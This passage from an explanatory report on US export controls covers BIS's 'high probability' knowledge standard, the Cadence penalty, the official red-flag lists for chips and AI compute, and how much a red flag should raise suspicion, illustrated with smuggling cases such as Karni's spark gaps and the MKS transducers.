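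Cadence then let CSCC transfer its contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that BIS had not yet listed. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained addresses it could verify, and had Phytium sign an assurance that nobody from a listed organisation would use the products. But the head of CSCC had already written to a senior executive that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", another name for Phytium, and an employee preparing an audit that December also remarked that the two were the same customer. Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred software and technology to Phytium although it knew that the earlier exports had been illegal. General Prohibition Ten forbids this even when the recipient is not on the Entity List, and the signed assurance gave Cadence little protection because its own files contradicted it.

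The plea covers at least 56 exports, including loans of equipment, worth about $45.3 million. The department's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), lists at least 59. The maximum fine was twice the gain, or about $90.6 million. Prosecutors took off 20 per cent for cooperation and remedial work, which left $72.5 million. Cadence received no credit for coming forward because it had not reported the violations voluntarily and in time. It also agreed to forfeit the $45.3 million and to spend three years on probation.

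BIS announced a separate civil penalty in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). After credits for overlapping payments, the total for both agencies was more than $140.6 million.

The Cadence case shows how a company can become liable through its employees. It is less useful as a test of the "high probability" standard, because several employees actually knew who the customer was.

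### The 2004 proposal

The EAR set no numerical threshold for "high probability". BIS tried to clarify the standard in an October 2004 proposal, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor*. Under the proposal, a company would have had knowledge of a fact if a reasonable person in its position would have concluded that the fact was "more likely than not". The proposal would also have let officials infer knowledge from evidence other than disregard or avoidance of facts, and it would have expanded the list of red flags from 12 to 23.

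BIS also offered exporters a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties if they followed a set procedure. A company would first obtain any licence that the item or destination required, check the parties against government lists and resolve any red flags. It would then report the red flags to BIS and explain how it had resolved them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. It could agree, ask for more information or send an "is informed" notice. The protection would not cover a company that had withheld material facts or was actually aware that the forbidden circumstance was more likely than not.

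BIS said the new definition would not change its policy, because companies already treated a fact that was more likely than not as highly probable. Many exporters disagreed. David Kirby of the firm CustomsPoint wrote that most people would take "more likely than not" to mean 51 per cent or more, and "high probability" to mean perhaps 80 to 100 per cent. A distributor that thinks there is a 60 per cent chance its pumps are for a weapons plant would need a licence on BIS's reading but not on the reading Kirby described. The Industry Coalition objected that the "reasonable person" test would turn negligence into knowledge. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the existing definition "well settled" and compared the new standard to flipping a coin.

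Other companies found both versions vague. The computer maker Sun Microsystems called them "highly subjective" and argued that the idea of knowledge fits a person better than a multinational with thousands of employees in 90 or more countries. Such a company's marketing department might know something about a customer that nobody in shipping does. Sun also worried about arbitrary enforcement over cheap, widely available goods. It wanted a simpler safe harbour for these, under which an exporter without actual knowledge of a problem would only have to check customers against official lists.

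BIS mainly responded to such worries by saying that borderline probabilities seldom matter in practice. It expected a business that had reason to believe a sale needed a licence to apply for one or give up the sale, whichever phrase the regulations used. BIS also proposed to state that an inquiry need only be reasonable for a company in the exporter's circumstances. A manufacturer negotiating a custom order in an industry it knows well would have to do more than a distributor of off-the-shelf equipment.

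The first argument is more convincing for expensive goods than for cheap ones. The Industry Coalition said a licence usually takes 60 to 90 days, which would be unreasonable for a box of computer cables but may be tolerable for an order of AI servers worth millions of dollars. The exporter may still lose the server order to a foreign competitor while it waits.

Few exporters wanted the safe harbour in the form BIS offered. They could not apply for a licence while BIS was reviewing their report, and those with serious doubts about a sale could not use the safe harbour at all. The Industry Coalition compared it to a bank that lends only to people who can prove they don't need the money. According to BIS's summary of a March 2005 meeting, Maarten Sengers of Black Sengers and Associates said exporters already had a safe harbour because they could get a licence. A Commerce Department lawyer said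 at the same meeting that the new definition was meant to help the public understand the rules, but acknowledged that many commenters did not see it that way.

In October 2006 BIS withdrew the proposal in a notice with the same title (2006), citing the comments and its own review of the regulations. The regulations kept the "high probability" wording that exporters had defended, but exporters got no safe harbour.

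### "High probability" since 2024

BIS has since found more uses for the old definition. In guidance of 10 July 2024, it described several kinds of letter that warn companies about parties who may not be on any public list. Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* explains how they differ:

| Letter | What BIS tells the company | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
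| Supplier-list letter | A foreign party has supplied, or helped to supply, destinations or users of concern | Check any transaction with that party closely for red flags |
| Project Guardian request | Watch for a particular party, or for inquiries about a particular item | Refuse or suspend the order and contact a BIS agent |
| Red-flag letter | One of the company's own customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item | Investigate further, and resolve the red flags or get a licence |

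These letters alert a company to a specific suspicion, which makes it much harder to claim ignorance later, but unlike an "is informed" notice, they do not themselves impose a licence requirement. If the company goes ahead without a licence and without resolving the red flag, BIS will treat this as an aggravating factor. BIS also advised exporters of certain goods that Russia seeks for its weapons to check customers against the Trade Integrity Project, a private database of companies that have shipped such goods to Russia. A match can be a reason for further checks even if the exporter has never received a letter.

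In October 2024 BIS issued guidance to banks, which are mainly exposed through General Prohibition Ten because they finance other companies' exports. Institute for Financial Integrity's *Calibrating the Crosshairs* (2024) reports that BIS singled out four red flags that "may be sufficient to constitute knowledge":

- a customer refuses to give details such as the end user, the end use or who owns the company
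- a party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list
- a party shares premises with a listed one, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion
- a payment due to come from a country of concern is rerouted through another country or company at the last minute

Under BIS's guidance for exporters, a red flag is a reason to inquire. For banks, however, BIS has suggested that one of these four may itself establish knowledge, and it recommends that a bank conduct no further transactions if it cannot resolve the problem. This is demanding because a bank handling a wire transfer often does not know what goods the payment is for.

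BIS took the idea further on 13 May 2025, in guidance on advanced Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend processors. As the law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) explains, BIS reasons that the foreign direct product rules probably cover these chips, because their designers or manufacturers are likely to have used American technology or software. There is therefore a "high probability" that somebody needed a BIS licence to design or make them. If nobody obtained one, the chips are the product of a violation, and General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone who knows this from buying, financing or using them.

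The warning applies to people and companies worldwide. A company running a data centre in the Gulf on Ascend chips could break US law without buying anything from an American company. Hughes Hubbard concluded that operators wanting to comply would have to stop using the chips until the supplier confirmed it had BIS authorisation or someone obtained it.

The high probability usually comes from facts about a particular sale. Here BIS announced a high probability for a whole class of products, so a user who has read the announcement can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. But even if a licence was probably necessary, there was a violation only if BIS had not granted one, and a data centre cannot easily check that.

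BIS had issued more warnings than penalties on this basis. A December 2024 Senate report criticised BIS for never having imposed significant penalties on companies that knew of a high probability of a violation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025). BIS included the full definition of knowledge in a later penalty order against the chip company Alpha and Omega. Michael Huneke, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, said the case did not rest on the high-probability theory, but that BIS might be "previewing" one that would.

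## What do the official lists of red flags contain?

BIS's main list of red flags follows the six steps in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR. The list had 29 entries in January 2026. BIS describes them as illustrations, so a seller who notices a suspicious circumstance that isn't listed still has to inquire. Sales and shipping staff could notice most of the first twelve during their work, but many of the later ones require an engineer or someone who can trace a customer's owners.

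BIS does not date the individual flags, so the dates below come from the supplement's amendment history, matched with the subjects of the rules BIS issued on those dates.

| Added | Flags | Subject | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By May 1997 | 1–12 | Evasive or implausible buyers; odd payment, routing or packaging | Sales and shipping staff |
| April 2013 | 13–14 | Parts for military equipment (and for satellites from May 2014) | Someone who knows the equipment and how much of it a country has |
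| October 2023 | 15–19 | Advanced chip production and supercomputers | Equipment makers and foundries |
| December 2024 | 20–27 | Mismatched equipment, unclear owners or licences, successors to listed firms, connected factories | Engineers, service technicians and compliance staff |
| January 2025 | 28 | Help with training AI models | Cloud providers |
| September 2025 | 29 | Ownership by listed parties | Whoever researches the customer's owners |

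After BIS withdrew its 2004 proposal for a longer list, the number stayed at twelve until 2013.

### The first twelve flags

Several of these flags can come up in an ordinary sales conversation. A customer may be reluctant to say what the product is for (flag 1) because it wants to protect a trade secret. A distributor may be evasive about whether the product is for domestic use or export (flag 12) because it doesn't yet know who will buy it. A start-up has little business background (flag 4). A purchasing agent calling on behalf of engineers may know little about the product's performance and still want it (flag 6).

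Other red flags concern orders that don't fit the buyer or the destination. The product may not match the buyer's line of business (2), as in BIS's example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, but a company expanding into a new trade can look just as odd. The product may also be too advanced for the destination (3), such as chip-making equipment for a country without an electronics industry, though that order could make sense if someone is building the country's first factory. BIS also gives the example of a customer who wants 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts.

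A buyer that offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally be financed (5) may want to avoid a bank's questions, or may have poor credit. A buyer that turns down routine installation, training or maintenance (7) may not want the supplier's technicians to see the site, or may have its own good technicians.

Shipping staff are better placed to notice vague delivery dates or an out-of-the-way destination (8), a freight forwarder named as the final destination (9), an abnormal route (10), or packaging that doesn't suit the destination or shipping method (11). These signs can also have innocent explanations. A customer whose building is behind schedule can't give a firm delivery date, and mines are often in remote places. The forwarder may be storing the goods for the customer, the odd route may be the cheapest, and the warehouse may have used the crates it had on hand.

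The European Commission annexed a similar list to a non-binding 2019 recommendation on compliance programmes, and based it partly on questions that the Wassenaar Arrangement had drawn up for industry. The Commission grouped the signs under the product, the end use and end user, the shipment, and the finance and contract terms. Many match BIS's first twelve, but the Commission also told exporters to look more closely at a keen foreign buyer if their product is still in development or has found few customers in their home market. The European list has no counterpart to BIS's later entries on transistor counts and connected factories.

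### Military parts and chip production

In 2013 the United States began moving less sensitive military items from the State Department's munitions list to the EAR, where they became the "600 series", and BIS added two flags for them. Flag 13 describes an order for enough parts to service a hundred machines of a certain type when the seller knows that the country has only two, or none. The parts may not need a licence for that country. To notice the mismatch, the seller has to know roughly how many parts each machine uses and how many machines the country has. The order could still be innocent, for example if the buyer repairs equipment for neighbouring countries. Flag 14 covers signs that a military or satellite item may go on to a country in group D:5. A sales manager might see such a sign in a customer's correspondence about its Chinese branch, though the branch may sell something unrelated.

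BIS added the next five flags in its October 2023 chip rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Most concern "advanced-node" chips, BIS's term for the most advanced generations of logic and memory chips. Flag 15 applies to a customer whose website or marketing material indicated before 7 October 2022 that it could develop or produce such chips. BIS issued its first chip controls on that date, which gave Chinese chip makers good reason to remove such claims. An exporter may therefore need an archived copy of the site, and the claims on it may have been exaggerated.

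Flag 16 applies when a customer says it will not make advanced chips but orders items that factories use exclusively or predominantly to make them. An equipment engineer would see the contradiction, although the customer might want the tool for research on older chips. Flag 17 applies when a customer is known to make items for companies in D:5 or Macau that are involved with supercomputers. Flag 18 applies when a customer intends to make supercomputers or restricted chips. Account managers may learn of either from the customer's other projects or business plans, which may be unrelated to the current order.

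Flag 19, the most technical, applies to a foundry with an advanced production line that is making, or wants to make, a product for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The flag is raised if the product will combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, as large AI chips usually do. The foundry can again estimate the number of transistors from the area of the silicon. This method can greatly overestimate the count, so a result below the limit is safe. In borderline cases, the foundry can run design-checking software on the chip's layout file.

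If the foundry knows that several of its small chips will share a package, it has to add up their transistors, but it doesn't have to count those on another foundry's chips. A designer could therefore stay under the limit at each foundry by splitting the order between two. A chip over the limit may also turn out to fall outside the control entries once someone calculates its performance. In January 2025, BIS added the stricter presumption that foundries now apply to advanced chips, saying that the public had asked for more due-diligence procedures.

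### Mismatches, successors and connected buildings

BIS added eight more flags in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Flag 20 applies when a factory that makes older chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones. The equipment maker can see the mismatch, but the factory may just want a newer machine that can also make older chips.

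Flag 21 covers orders whose final owner or user is uncertain. In BIS's example, a distributor with no factory orders chip-making equipment that the supplier would normally customise or install for the end user. The distributor can't be the end user, but it may well have an honest customer that it can name when the supplier asks. BIS says this flag matters particularly for advanced computing items, where the seller would typically know who the user is.

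Two flags are specific to service departments. A customer may ask for repairs to a machine that needed an export licence and probably never had one (flag 22), or to a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence (flag 23). The technician may be the only person from the supplier who sees the alteration. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a mislaid licence or a harmless modification, but until the company finds out, a repair could break the ban on servicing illegally exported goods.

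Two flags deal with companies that may be carrying on the work of a firm on the Entity List under another name. Flag 24 applies when a new customer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed firm, especially if the supplier used to sell that firm much the same thing. Compliance staff could find the overlap in company filings, and engineers may recognise people they used to work with. The overlap may be innocent, since engineers change jobs. Flag 25 applies when a new customer wants an item that the supplier designed or modified for a firm that is now listed. The supplier's own engineers are best placed to recognise the design, and would have to consider whether the new customer just has the same technical problem. Cadence faced a related situation when Phytium took over CSCC's contracts.

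An innocent explanation is harder to establish for the last two flags from December 2024. Flag 26 concerns certain chip-making equipment made outside the United States. If such a machine contains even one integrated circuit, as practically every modern one does, that is a red flag that a US foreign direct product rule covers the machine. To resolve the flag, the manufacturer would have to trace how its suppliers made those chips.

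Flag 27 applies when a factory making older chips is physically connected, for example by a bridge or tunnel, to a building used for advanced production. A field engineer could notice the connection on a visit, and anyone could see it in a good satellite photograph. Even if the connection leads only to a shared canteen, BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless it has issued an advisory opinion that the production technology in question is not advanced.

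BIS states at the start of the supplement that its guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". That is true enough of the flag about a bakery ordering lasers, but flag 27 is closer to a rule than a warning sign, because in it BIS sets out how it will apply a licence requirement and allows only one way to avoid it.

### Flag 28 and model training

The AI Diffusion Rule added Flag 28 in January 2025. The flag applied to cloud companies helping to train AI models for customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside a listed group of close US allies. It covered only models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fell under ECCN 4E091, a new control entry for the unpublished weights of very large models.

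BIS reasoned that a customer can easily copy weights to another country, and that the cloud company might then have aided an illegal export. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If the customer did, the company had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. A cloud company could see the size of the training job and look up where the customer was headquartered. An honest customer might plan to run the finished model in the same data centre where it was trained, so that the weights would never leave the country.

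Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Flag 28 nevertheless remained in the supplement. Morrison Foerster wrote that this left it unclear which parts of the rule were still valid, including parts that restated older BIS guidance.

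The November 2026 rule removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the firm. In the same document, BIS amended part 732, which contains the red flags, and said it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule's other changes, so it almost certainly deleted flag 28. Even if the flag's text survives, it refers to a control entry that no longer exists. For cloud companies with Chinese customers, the relevant control is now the new licence requirement for data centres.

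### Flag 29 and the affiliates rule

Flag 29 comes from the affiliates rule of September 2025, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. Before then, Entity List restrictions generally applied to a listed company but not to its legally distinct subsidiaries. BIS extended them to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. It did the same for the military end-user list and for some parties under Treasury sanctions.

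The stakes of several listed owners are added together, and indirect ownership also counts (Federal Register, 2025). If one listed company holds 30 per cent of a chip distributor and another holds 20 per cent, the distributor is restricted. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a distributor, the distributor is also restricted, even though the listed company's effective share is only a quarter. When the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*.

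Flag 29 applies when a seller knows that a foreign party to the sale has a listed owner, or an unlisted owner that is itself restricted because of who owns it. The seller then has an "affirmative duty" to find out what percentage that owner holds. If it can't, it must get any licence that the owner's restrictions would require, unless a licence exception is available. With most other flags, a seller who can't find an explanation doesn't automatically need a licence, but risks BIS treating it as having known of the problem.

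Compliance staff might find the owner in a company register or an annual report. The innocent explanation is that the listed company's stake is too small to give it a say in the business. But Paul Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* notes that BIS also treats a substantial minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag. The government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties, does not include unlisted affiliates, so searching it for the customer's name is not enough.

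Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes the affiliates rule as one of strict liability, meaning that a seller can break it without knowing that the customer has a listed owner.

None of this is currently in force. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). The rule was due to return automatically after that, but BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The extension also covers the changes to part 732, which include flag 29, so the flag will return then unless BIS acts again.

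China made a matching concession. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry would suspend its own restrictions on those companies for another two months from 10 November, citing the latest round of trade talks. Whether American exporters must work out a customer's ownership percentages therefore depends partly on trade negotiations that have little to do with that customer.

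BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would reduce licence applications by 245. That is a small number for such a broad rule, but it excludes the work of researching customers who turn out not to need a licence. Blank Rome says exporters should still check a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries for red flags during the suspension.

Sellers of advanced AI chips get less relief than others because a separate rule covers companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A law-firm note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), advises these sellers to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owners, wherever the customer operates.

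### The May 2025 flags for AI chips

After identifying schemes to divert advanced chips and the servers that contain them, BIS published eleven red flags for these products on 13 May 2025 to supplement the general list. Several expressly cover customers inside the United States, since a domestic buyer can export the servers later. The observers and innocent explanations in this table are examples and do not come from BIS.

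| Flag | Who could observe it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022 | A supplier with complete sales records | The company is new, or has only recently taken up AI |
| 2. It received some before then and far more afterwards | The same supplier | Demand for AI grew |
| 3. It gives a home address and no other place of use, for more chips than one person needs | Order desk | The founder works from home and has not yet rented space for the servers |
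| 4. It has little or no online presence, or its English and foreign-language websites differ suspiciously | Compliance staff who read both languages | The company is new, or its translation is out of date |
| 5. The installation address is unknown, or the seller cannot establish where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered | Seller or distributor | The customer has not signed a lease, or investment funds own it |
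| 6. The consignee is a business that would not normally need many AI chips, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder | Shipping staff or carrier | The forwarder is holding the servers for a named customer |
| 7. The customer shares an address with a party on a US screening list, or has a similar one | Anyone who searches the list by address | Both rent offices in the same tower |
| 8. The end user's address is not its own premises but, for example, a law office or virtual office | Compliance staff or delivery driver | The company uses its lawyer's office as its registered address |
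| 9. The purchaser's address is in a country for which the chips need a licence | Order desk | The purchaser has a licence, or the servers are for a site elsewhere |
| 10. The data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the servers | Data centre operator or server engineer | The site is still under construction |
| 11. A cloud company does not or cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China | Cloud company | It sells through resellers and does not know all the users |

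Flags 1 and 2 cover many honest customers. A company that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 raises the first flag. One that did buy them raises the second if its purchases have since grown a lot. Only a customer whose purchases stayed fairly steady through the AI boom avoids both. A seller may also be unable to apply these flags properly, because its records don't show what the customer bought from competitors.

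Flag 5 is more useful, because the location of the customer's ultimate parent can determine whether the sale needs a licence at all.

### Certificates, site visits and megawatts

Besides the red flags, BIS set out checks for new customers and cloud companies, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which includes most of Europe and allies such as Japan. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated (particularly if it was after October 2022), who owns it, and whether the order fits its line of business. Before doing any business, they should also tell the customer that the chips would need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some allies, which makes it harder for the customer to claim ignorance later.

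The customer should then sign a certificate that names the parties to the sale, the end user and the intended use, and promise not to pass on the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A refusal to sign may be a red flag. BIS also suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence, and having every customer agree to pass the export rules on to its own buyers. Sellers should check the answers for errors, such as a telephone number from a different country than the supposed end user.

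One of the suggested certificates doesn't quite match flag 11. The flag concerns cloud companies that cannot rule out having users headquartered in China, but a company signing the certificate states only that it does not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. A provider whose Chinese customers only run finished models could sign it truthfully and still raise the flag.

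A data centre's power and cooling are harder to fake than a website. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a hundred of them need about a megawatt before cooling. If the named data centre has only 200 kilowatts to spare, it can run about twenty, and the seller should find out where the other eighty are going. They may be going to a second site, or the data centre may be expecting a new power connection. As a best practice, BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site, or send independent certified auditors, to check the data centre's written attestation. An auditor can check serial numbers and electrical equipment, but someone could still move the servers after the visit.

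BIS also advises sellers to look more closely at data centres that can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. On the same arithmetic, that is about 1,000 H200 servers, or 8,000 chips. A data centre that is too small for the order suggests that the chips are going somewhere else. In one this large, the chips may well stay on site, but BIS is concerned that the operator could rent them out to train models for companies from China and other countries of concern. Many ordinary commercial data centres are at least this large, and a seller can't tell from the outside who the tenants are.

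## How much does a red flag tell a seller?

BIS tells sellers to inquire when they notice a red flag, but not how suspicious they should be. That depends on how common diverters are among the seller's customers and on how often honest customers show the same sign.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chip distributor takes on 1,000 new customers, of whom 2 per cent, or 20, are diverters. When asked where the chips will go, 80 per cent of diverters and 20 per cent of honest customers give vague answers. The distributor therefore gets vague answers from 16 diverters and 196 honest customers. The chance that a customer who answers vaguely is a diverter is 16 in 212, or about 7.5 per cent. That is almost four times the original 2 per cent, but the customer is still very likely to be honest.

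The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the distributor asks anything, the odds that a customer is a diverter are 2 to 98. The sign is four times as common among diverters as among honest firms, so the odds become 8 to 98, which is again about 7.5 per cent. Statisticians call this multiplier of four the likelihood ratio. Each further sign of the same strength multiplies the odds by four, as long as the signs are independent. Signs are independent if diverters who show one are no more likely than other diverters to show another, and the same is true among honest firms.

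| Independent signs | Diverters who show them (of 20) | Honest firms that show them (of 980) | Chance that such a customer is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None checked | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Two | about 13 | about 39 | 25% |
| Three | about 10 | about 8 | 57% |

A 57 per cent probability would have counted as knowledge under BIS's abandoned 2004 definition, but perhaps not under the current one. If the distributor refused only customers with all three signs, it would lose about 8 honest firms and still sell to half of the diverters.

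### Signs that come together

Many of the signs on BIS's lists are not independent. A start-up may have little business background, little web presence and no record of buying advanced chips before October 2022, all because it is new. Suppose that in the example every new company shows these three signs and no older company shows any of them. The three signs together then flag the same 16 diverters and 196 honest firms as before, so the probability that a flagged customer is a diverter is still 7.5 per cent. A compliance officer who treated the three flags as independent would put it at 57 per cent.

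A sign can be useful even if most diverters don't show it, provided that honest customers almost never do. If one diverter in ten shows it but only one honest firm in a thousand does, the distributor will see it in about two diverters and one honest firm. A customer who shows it then has about a 67 per cent chance of being a diverter.

The answer to an inquiry can also be more informative than the flag that prompted it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the distributor asks the 212 vague customers for written confirmation from their data centres, and that 95 per cent of the honest firms can provide it but only 30 per cent of the diverters can. About 21 customers fail, of whom 11 are diverters, so the probability that a customer who fails is a diverter is 53 per cent. Among those who pass, it falls to 2.5 per cent, close to what it was before the flag.

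Diverters may make up much less than 2 per cent of new customers. A case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, concerns a vacuum-equipment manufacturer that smugglers for Pakistan's nuclear programme had approached. Illicit enquiries were estimated at less than 0.1 per cent of those it received. This is a share of enquiries, not of new customers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2 per cent. But if the starting probability is 0.1 per cent, one sign of the strength used in the example raises it to only 0.4 per cent, and three independent signs raise it to about 6 per cent.

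### Two hundred spark gaps for a hospital

Weapons buyers sometimes give a sign that honest customers hardly ever would. One example involves triggered spark gaps, high-speed electrical switches that hospitals use in lithotripters, the machines that break up kidney stones. The switches can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 2003 US exporters needed a licence to send them to Pakistan but could generally send them to South Africa without one.

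That June, Humayun Khan, a businessman in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, an electronics trader in Cape Town, to buy some for a customer in Pakistan. Karni first approached the French sales representative of the manufacturer, PerkinElmer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005). The representative told him he needed a US export licence and would have to certify that the goods would stay in South Africa and not be used for any nuclear purpose. Karni backed out, but Khan persuaded him to try another source, and he ordered 200 through a broker in New Jersey.

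Karni's office told the broker that the end user was Baragwanath Hospital in Soweto. The obvious red flag was the quantity. A PerkinElmer spokesman said in Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) that customers most commonly ordered five or six. A spark gap in a lithotripter can fire hundreds of thousands of times, so a hospital rarely needs a new one. Baragwanath did not buy its first lithotripter until November 2004, and its staff had never heard of Karni. A call to the urology department would probably have shown that the story was false.

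An informant exposed it instead. In July 2003 an anonymous source in South Africa told US agents that Karni was buying 200 spark gaps for Pakistan. The agents approached PerkinElmer, which agreed to disable the devices before shipping them. John McKenna, who investigated the case, said in PBS's *Underground Market* that the informant's reports were accurate and came almost daily. Agents followed the first 66 spark gaps through Cape Town and the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. They arrested Karni when he landed in Denver on New Year's Day 2004. He pleaded guilty and received 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the investigators.

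PerkinElmer might have questioned the order even if the agents had not come, but there is no way to know. Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher at the University of Georgia, told Mother Jones there was a "fifty-fifty chance" that nobody would have discovered Karni's deals without the informant.

An earlier purchase suggests that a more careful buyer would have given the seller little reason for suspicion. In March 2003, four months before the tip-off, Karni bought an oscilloscope from a firm in New York State and sent it to Pakistan without the necessary licence. The model was useful for testing nuclear weapons and missiles, but it is normal for an electronics trader to order one oscilloscope.

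### The MKS transducers

The quantity was a weaker red flag in the case of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that makes pressure transducers. These sensors measure gas pressure, including the very low pressures inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. From 2009 to 2011 Sihai Cheng, a trader in Shanghai, supplied Iran with 1,185 of them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The sensors came through MKS's own sales office in Shanghai.

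The sales manager there, Qiang Hu, ran a scheme with several colleagues. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012), they ordered transducers under genuine customers' export licences and delivered the goods to other buyers. They also obtained licences in the name of a front company. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) adds that this company supposedly made medical plasma cleaning systems. The group kept two sets of books, showed the false set to auditors from headquarters, and charged its secret customers an average of 40 per cent extra.

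The people in Shanghai recognised the warning signs. Cheng emailed his Iranian partner that the MKS office had asked many questions about his customer, who he claimed was in Singapore, and had refused to deal with him when he would not give details. He then found an agent who worked with the office. The agent also worried that the goods might go to the Middle East, but the size of the order tempted him. His suspicions helped the two men work out what to hide, and they agreed to erase the serial numbers, route the payment through a relative's company and ship from Hong Kong.

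Headquarters saw much less. The first Iranian enquiry was for 790 transducers, but the buyers then advised ordering 50 to 150 at a time to avoid attention. According to Albright and colleagues, European companies and governments were by then suspicious of any enquiry for more than 50. But a genuine MKS customer in China might have a licence for 200 or more over two years, so an order for 100 would not stand out. An order of that size was a much stronger warning sign for a European supplier than for MKS, because fewer of the European supplier's honest customers would have placed one.

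Shipments to Shanghai rose unusually fast, which Albright and colleagues consider one of the few indications that US authorities could have noticed. But the office might simply have been selling more.

The authorities have not explained how they discovered the scheme. Ian Stewart, who headed a research project on illicit trade at King's College London, thought they likely learned of Cheng's network through intelligence rather than the licensing process. He noted in The Diplomat's *The Chinese Smuggler and the Iran Deal* (2016) that the US government had granted licences for the transducers. It had apparently even let the Shanghai office keep some in stock, probably because of the company's good reputation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Denying Export Privileges* records that Hu received 34 months in prison. Cheng received nine years. Prosecutors said that MKS was not a target.

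In both cases, outside information seems to have mattered more than a seller's vigilance, as it did when German intelligence alerted the French to the Optronic tubes. But court cases make red flags look less useful than they are, because when a seller notices one and turns down the order, there is usually no crime to prosecute. Court cases also leave out diversions that nobody has discovered.

### What companies notice and report

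In King's College London's *Case study UK civil nuclear company*, a British nuclear supplier said it found suspicious enquiries fairly easy to identify. But it only learned that one of its distributors had inadequate export checks after a middleman had tried to buy a sensitive product, and even then partly by coincidence. A company doesn't know how many suspicious enquiries it has missed, so it can't reliably judge how good it is at spotting them.

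A refusal may also send the buyer to another seller. Karni went from the French representative to the New Jersey broker, and Cheng went from the MKS office to its agent. A US indictment describes a similar search by Mac Aviation, an Irish trading company accused of buying fighter-aircraft parts for Iran. Albright and colleagues report that an American supplier repeatedly declined Mac Aviation's order for canopy panels, partly because it had too little information about the end user, and that at least one freight forwarder also refused. Mac Aviation then allegedly found another forwarder willing to pose as the recipient. The defendants deny the charges.

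If the first seller reports the enquiry, officials can warn the next one. But US companies have no general legal duty to report suspicious export requests, according to FreightWaves' *Partnering against export crime*. Many prefer not to get involved or fear that helping the government will draw them into an investigation. Even in the EU, where exporters must report a forbidden use they are aware of, a company that only suspects such a use can often decline the order without reporting it.

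The official figures are hard to interpret. Army Technology once cited Pentagon reports that suspicious foreign contacts with US defence companies had risen 43 per cent in a single year. This could mean that foreign buyers were trying harder, or that companies had become better at noticing and reporting them. To work out how reliable a red flag is, officials would also need to know how many honest customers showed the same sign, and companies have little reason to report those.

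### Goods for Russia after 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, published red flags for electronics and other goods that Russia needs for its weapons. They told banks and exporters to watch for companies founded after the invasion in countries that had not joined the controls, customers that had bought none of these goods before the invasion, and customers whose purchases had risen sharply since. BIS later used much the same flags for AI chips, with October 2022 as the cutoff date.

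These flags are probably more informative for Russia than for AI. Few honest companies in Kyrgyzstan or Armenia had a reason to start importing large quantities of microchips in the spring of 2022, but companies all over the world had a reason to start buying AI chips after ChatGPT appeared that November.

In September 2023 FinCEN said that, over roughly the previous year, banks had reported nearly $1 billion in transactions they suspected of evading the Russia controls. That total doesn't show how much trade was stopped, because some of the transactions may have been innocent and some of the goods may have arrived before the bank filed its report.

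### Evaders, reluctant sellers and honest customers

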